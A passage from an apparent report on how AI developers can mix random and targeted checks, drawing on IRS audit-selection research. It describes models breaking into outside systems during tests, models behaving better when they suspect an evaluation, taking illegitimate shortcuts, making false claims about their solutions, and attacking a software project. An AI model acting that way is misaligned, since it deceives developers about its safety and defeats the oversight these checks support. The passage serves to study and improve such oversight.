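Random audits are expensive, though, and many fall on people who have paid what they owe. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and accurately estimate the total. They used data from random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different selection methods, each of which could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

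| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimated total | Spread of that error between runs | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| At random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

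Ranking tax returns by predicted underpayment found more than three times as much money as random selection, but its estimate of the total was off by 16.4% on average. Choosing 10% of the returns at random cut this error to 6.1% and found about 5% less money, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Henderson and colleagues propose the last method, which sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, picks a group at random, favoring those with higher risk, and then picks a return at random within that group. Every return has some chance of an audit, and the auditors know that chance, so they can correct for it afterwards by counting a return with a 1 in 2 chance as two returns and one with a 1 in 50 chance as 50.

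This removes nearly all the average error, but any single estimate can be far off. If a return selected with a 1-in-50 chance hides a large debt, the method counts that debt 50 times. With different settings, the method found $40.5 million and the spread fell to 24.5%. An authority that needs one reliable figure this year might prefer a small, steady error to an estimate that is right only on average.

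Pure ranking found so much money partly because its predictions were imprecise. It often selected tax returns that turned out to be ordinary, so it explored the population by accident. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not happen with a larger population and budget. It may not happen in AI testing either, since a developer's ranking may put the same three components at the top every year.

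The audit selection methods that found more unpaid tax tended to select people with higher incomes. Henderson and colleagues also tried a method that gave extra priority to returns whose underpayment was hard to predict, in the hope of learning more from them. It audited people with high incomes even more often than pure ranking did, without finding more tax. The predictions for these people had larger errors, so they kept getting extra priority.

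The same could happen to an AI team that ranks components by how unsure it is about them. More testing helps if the team is unsure because nobody has examined a component. It helps much less if the component behaves differently from one run to the next, yet that component would stay near the top of the list and take testing time from other components.

Tax and safety inspectors choose among thousands of similar cases and can measure what each check achieved, whereas AI developers have only a few major systems and few disasters to learn from. Evidence from tax and safety inspections therefore applies best to things that AI developers also have in large numbers, such as agent sessions, code changes and test records. It gives little guidance on how to divide verification time between the risks of biological weapons and sabotage.

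### A blind spot in a search for incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for tests in which its models had broken into outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company first used an AI agent to find the records of tests that might have had internet access. It scanned about 141,000 of them and identified three incidents.

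That search had missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. It then ran a much larger search, covering roughly 481 million records. Software first filtered the records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that remained, about 2%. The company found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

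A random sample would almost certainly have missed the four incidents themselves. If each had been a single record among the 481 million, a random sample of 141,000 would have had about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. To find a very rare and serious event, a developer needs to run a lightweight scan on every record.

The first search assumed that Anthropic knew which tests had internet access. Random checks of the records left out of that search could have tested this assumption. If 5% of those records had involved internet access, a random sample of 60 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The real share may have been much smaller, which would have required a larger sample.

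Stratifying the random checks by partner might have worked better still. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An engineer who picked a few tests from each partner at random and checked whether they were offline could well have found the fault before any model did. Such a check takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to suspect that partner.

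### Tests that developers and models recognise

A developer that runs the same test before every release will gradually adjust its models to that test, even if nobody intends to cheat, because engineers keep the training changes that raise the score and drop the ones that lower it. After a year, the score may have improved much more than the model's behaviour in real use.

The coding-agent company can measure this by hiding a third of its test tasks from the engineers who train and tune the agent. If the agent passes 95% of the tasks the engineers know and 80% of equally difficult hidden ones, most of the 15-point gap probably comes from tuning. The hidden tasks stop being useful once engineers use the results to make decisions, so the company will need to replace these tasks regularly.

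Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that this suspicion had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In a British government evaluation, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test (UK AISI, 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

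How much this changes the results is less clear, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. In June, the company had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

A small experiment suggests a larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, which it took in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it took the shortcut in 7% of attempts. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task,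 so peralice calls the results very tentative.

On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts only about a third as often as Opus 5.5, the next best model. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 made false statements about some of its solutions and exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that was not an obvious trap. It seemed to do these things about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer that used only the obvious traps would have concluded that the newer model was far more honest.

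OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of what the test was for made it do substantially better, and a wrong description made it do substantially worse.

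If this holds more widely, a model's guess about what a test measures matters more than whether it recognises the test. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may ignore a warning it would have respected in ordinary work. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right. Together, they suggest that a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in ordinary work, and that a developer cannot correct for the error by assuming it always goes in one direction.

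More tests of the same kind will not remove such an error. Suppose an agent breaks rules in 10% of real sessions but in only 2% of tests. After 100 tests, the company would estimate a rate of 2%, give or take about 3 percentage points. After 10,000 tests, it would still estimate 2%, but give or take only 0.3 points, so it would be much more confident in the same wrong estimate.

Improvement over time also becomes hard to interpret. When UK AISI repeated the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or better at recognising this scenario, or both.

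The coding-agent company can use a random sample of real sessions to estimate directly how its agent behaves in ordinary use. Real sessions are less suited to studying rare or dangerous situations, which may not come up in a year of ordinary work and which nobody should create with real customers. The company still needs tests for those situations, preferably of several kinds. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mixture of fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and open-ended auditing in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

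### How large should the random share be?

The number of random checks depends on what they are for, so no general figure follows from theory. Suppose the coding-agent company makes 10,000 code changes a quarter and has time for 100 careful checks.

| Aim | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| Copy the 10% share from the tax simulation | 10 |
| Have a 99% chance of noticing if 25% of changes are faulty | 17 |
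| Have a 99% chance of noticing if 5% are faulty | 90 |
| Have a 99% chance of noticing if 1% are faulty | About 450 |
| Deter a team that would lose 19 times what it gains | More than 500 |

The right number of random checks could therefore be anywhere from 10% of the company's total to more than it can carry out. The company has to decide how common a fault must be before it matters, which depends on the harm. It may be able to tolerate a 5% rate of untidy code but not a 1% rate of changes that weaken the monitor. It should probably check every change to monitoring code and use random selection for the rest.

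Deterrence is especially hard when there are many small items. If the company spread all 100 checks evenly, each change would have a 1% chance of being checked, which deters only a team that would lose more than 99 times as much if caught as it would gain if not. Auditing whole projects would work better, because with 200 projects the same 100 checks would give each one a 50% chance.

The share of random checks also depends on how far the company trusts its ranking. It should make more random checks when the ranking is new, or is for a new model, than when several rounds of random checks have supported it. The company can adjust the share by writing down what the ranking predicts and comparing it with what the random checks find. Suppose it expects problems in 1% of low-ranked changes, and 40 random checks of those changes find four. If the 1% were right, the chance of finding four or more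 would be less than one in a thousand, so the ranking needs repair, and the company should make more random checks until it knows why the prediction was wrong. Finding none would be consistent with the prediction, but also with a rate several times higher.

Random selection doesn't change what checkers look for, however large the sample. Staff who read 100 random sessions with a list of six known faults will probably record only those six. The company also needs some open-ended checks, in which an expert who has not seen the ranking can investigate anything that looks strange. No formula gives the chance that such a check will succeed, because nobody knows how many unanticipated faults there are. The choice of expert probably matters more than the number of hours spent.

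The company could reasonably start by reserving one of its 12 expert-weeks for random checks across all the deployment paths and another for open-ended work. If its ratings are right, the best plan for the remaining ten weeks prevents an expected loss of $22.4 million, compared with $23.9 million for the best plan using all 12. Even if the two reserved weeks find nothing, the company therefore gives up about 6% of the benefit, a modest loss while its ratings are untested. The lost share would be larger if it had only three weeks in all, and it might then limit the random checks to a day or two.

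Managers will be tempted to cut the random checks first, because targeted checks nearly always find more faults per hour. The IRS has faced this pressure. Henderson and colleagues note that its random sample has been shrinking and that critics object to the burden on honest taxpayers. Companies can resist the pressure by fixing the random share for a year at a time and judging random checks by how well they test the ranking. By that measure, a month of random checks that finds no faults is still useful if the sample was large enough to have found them.
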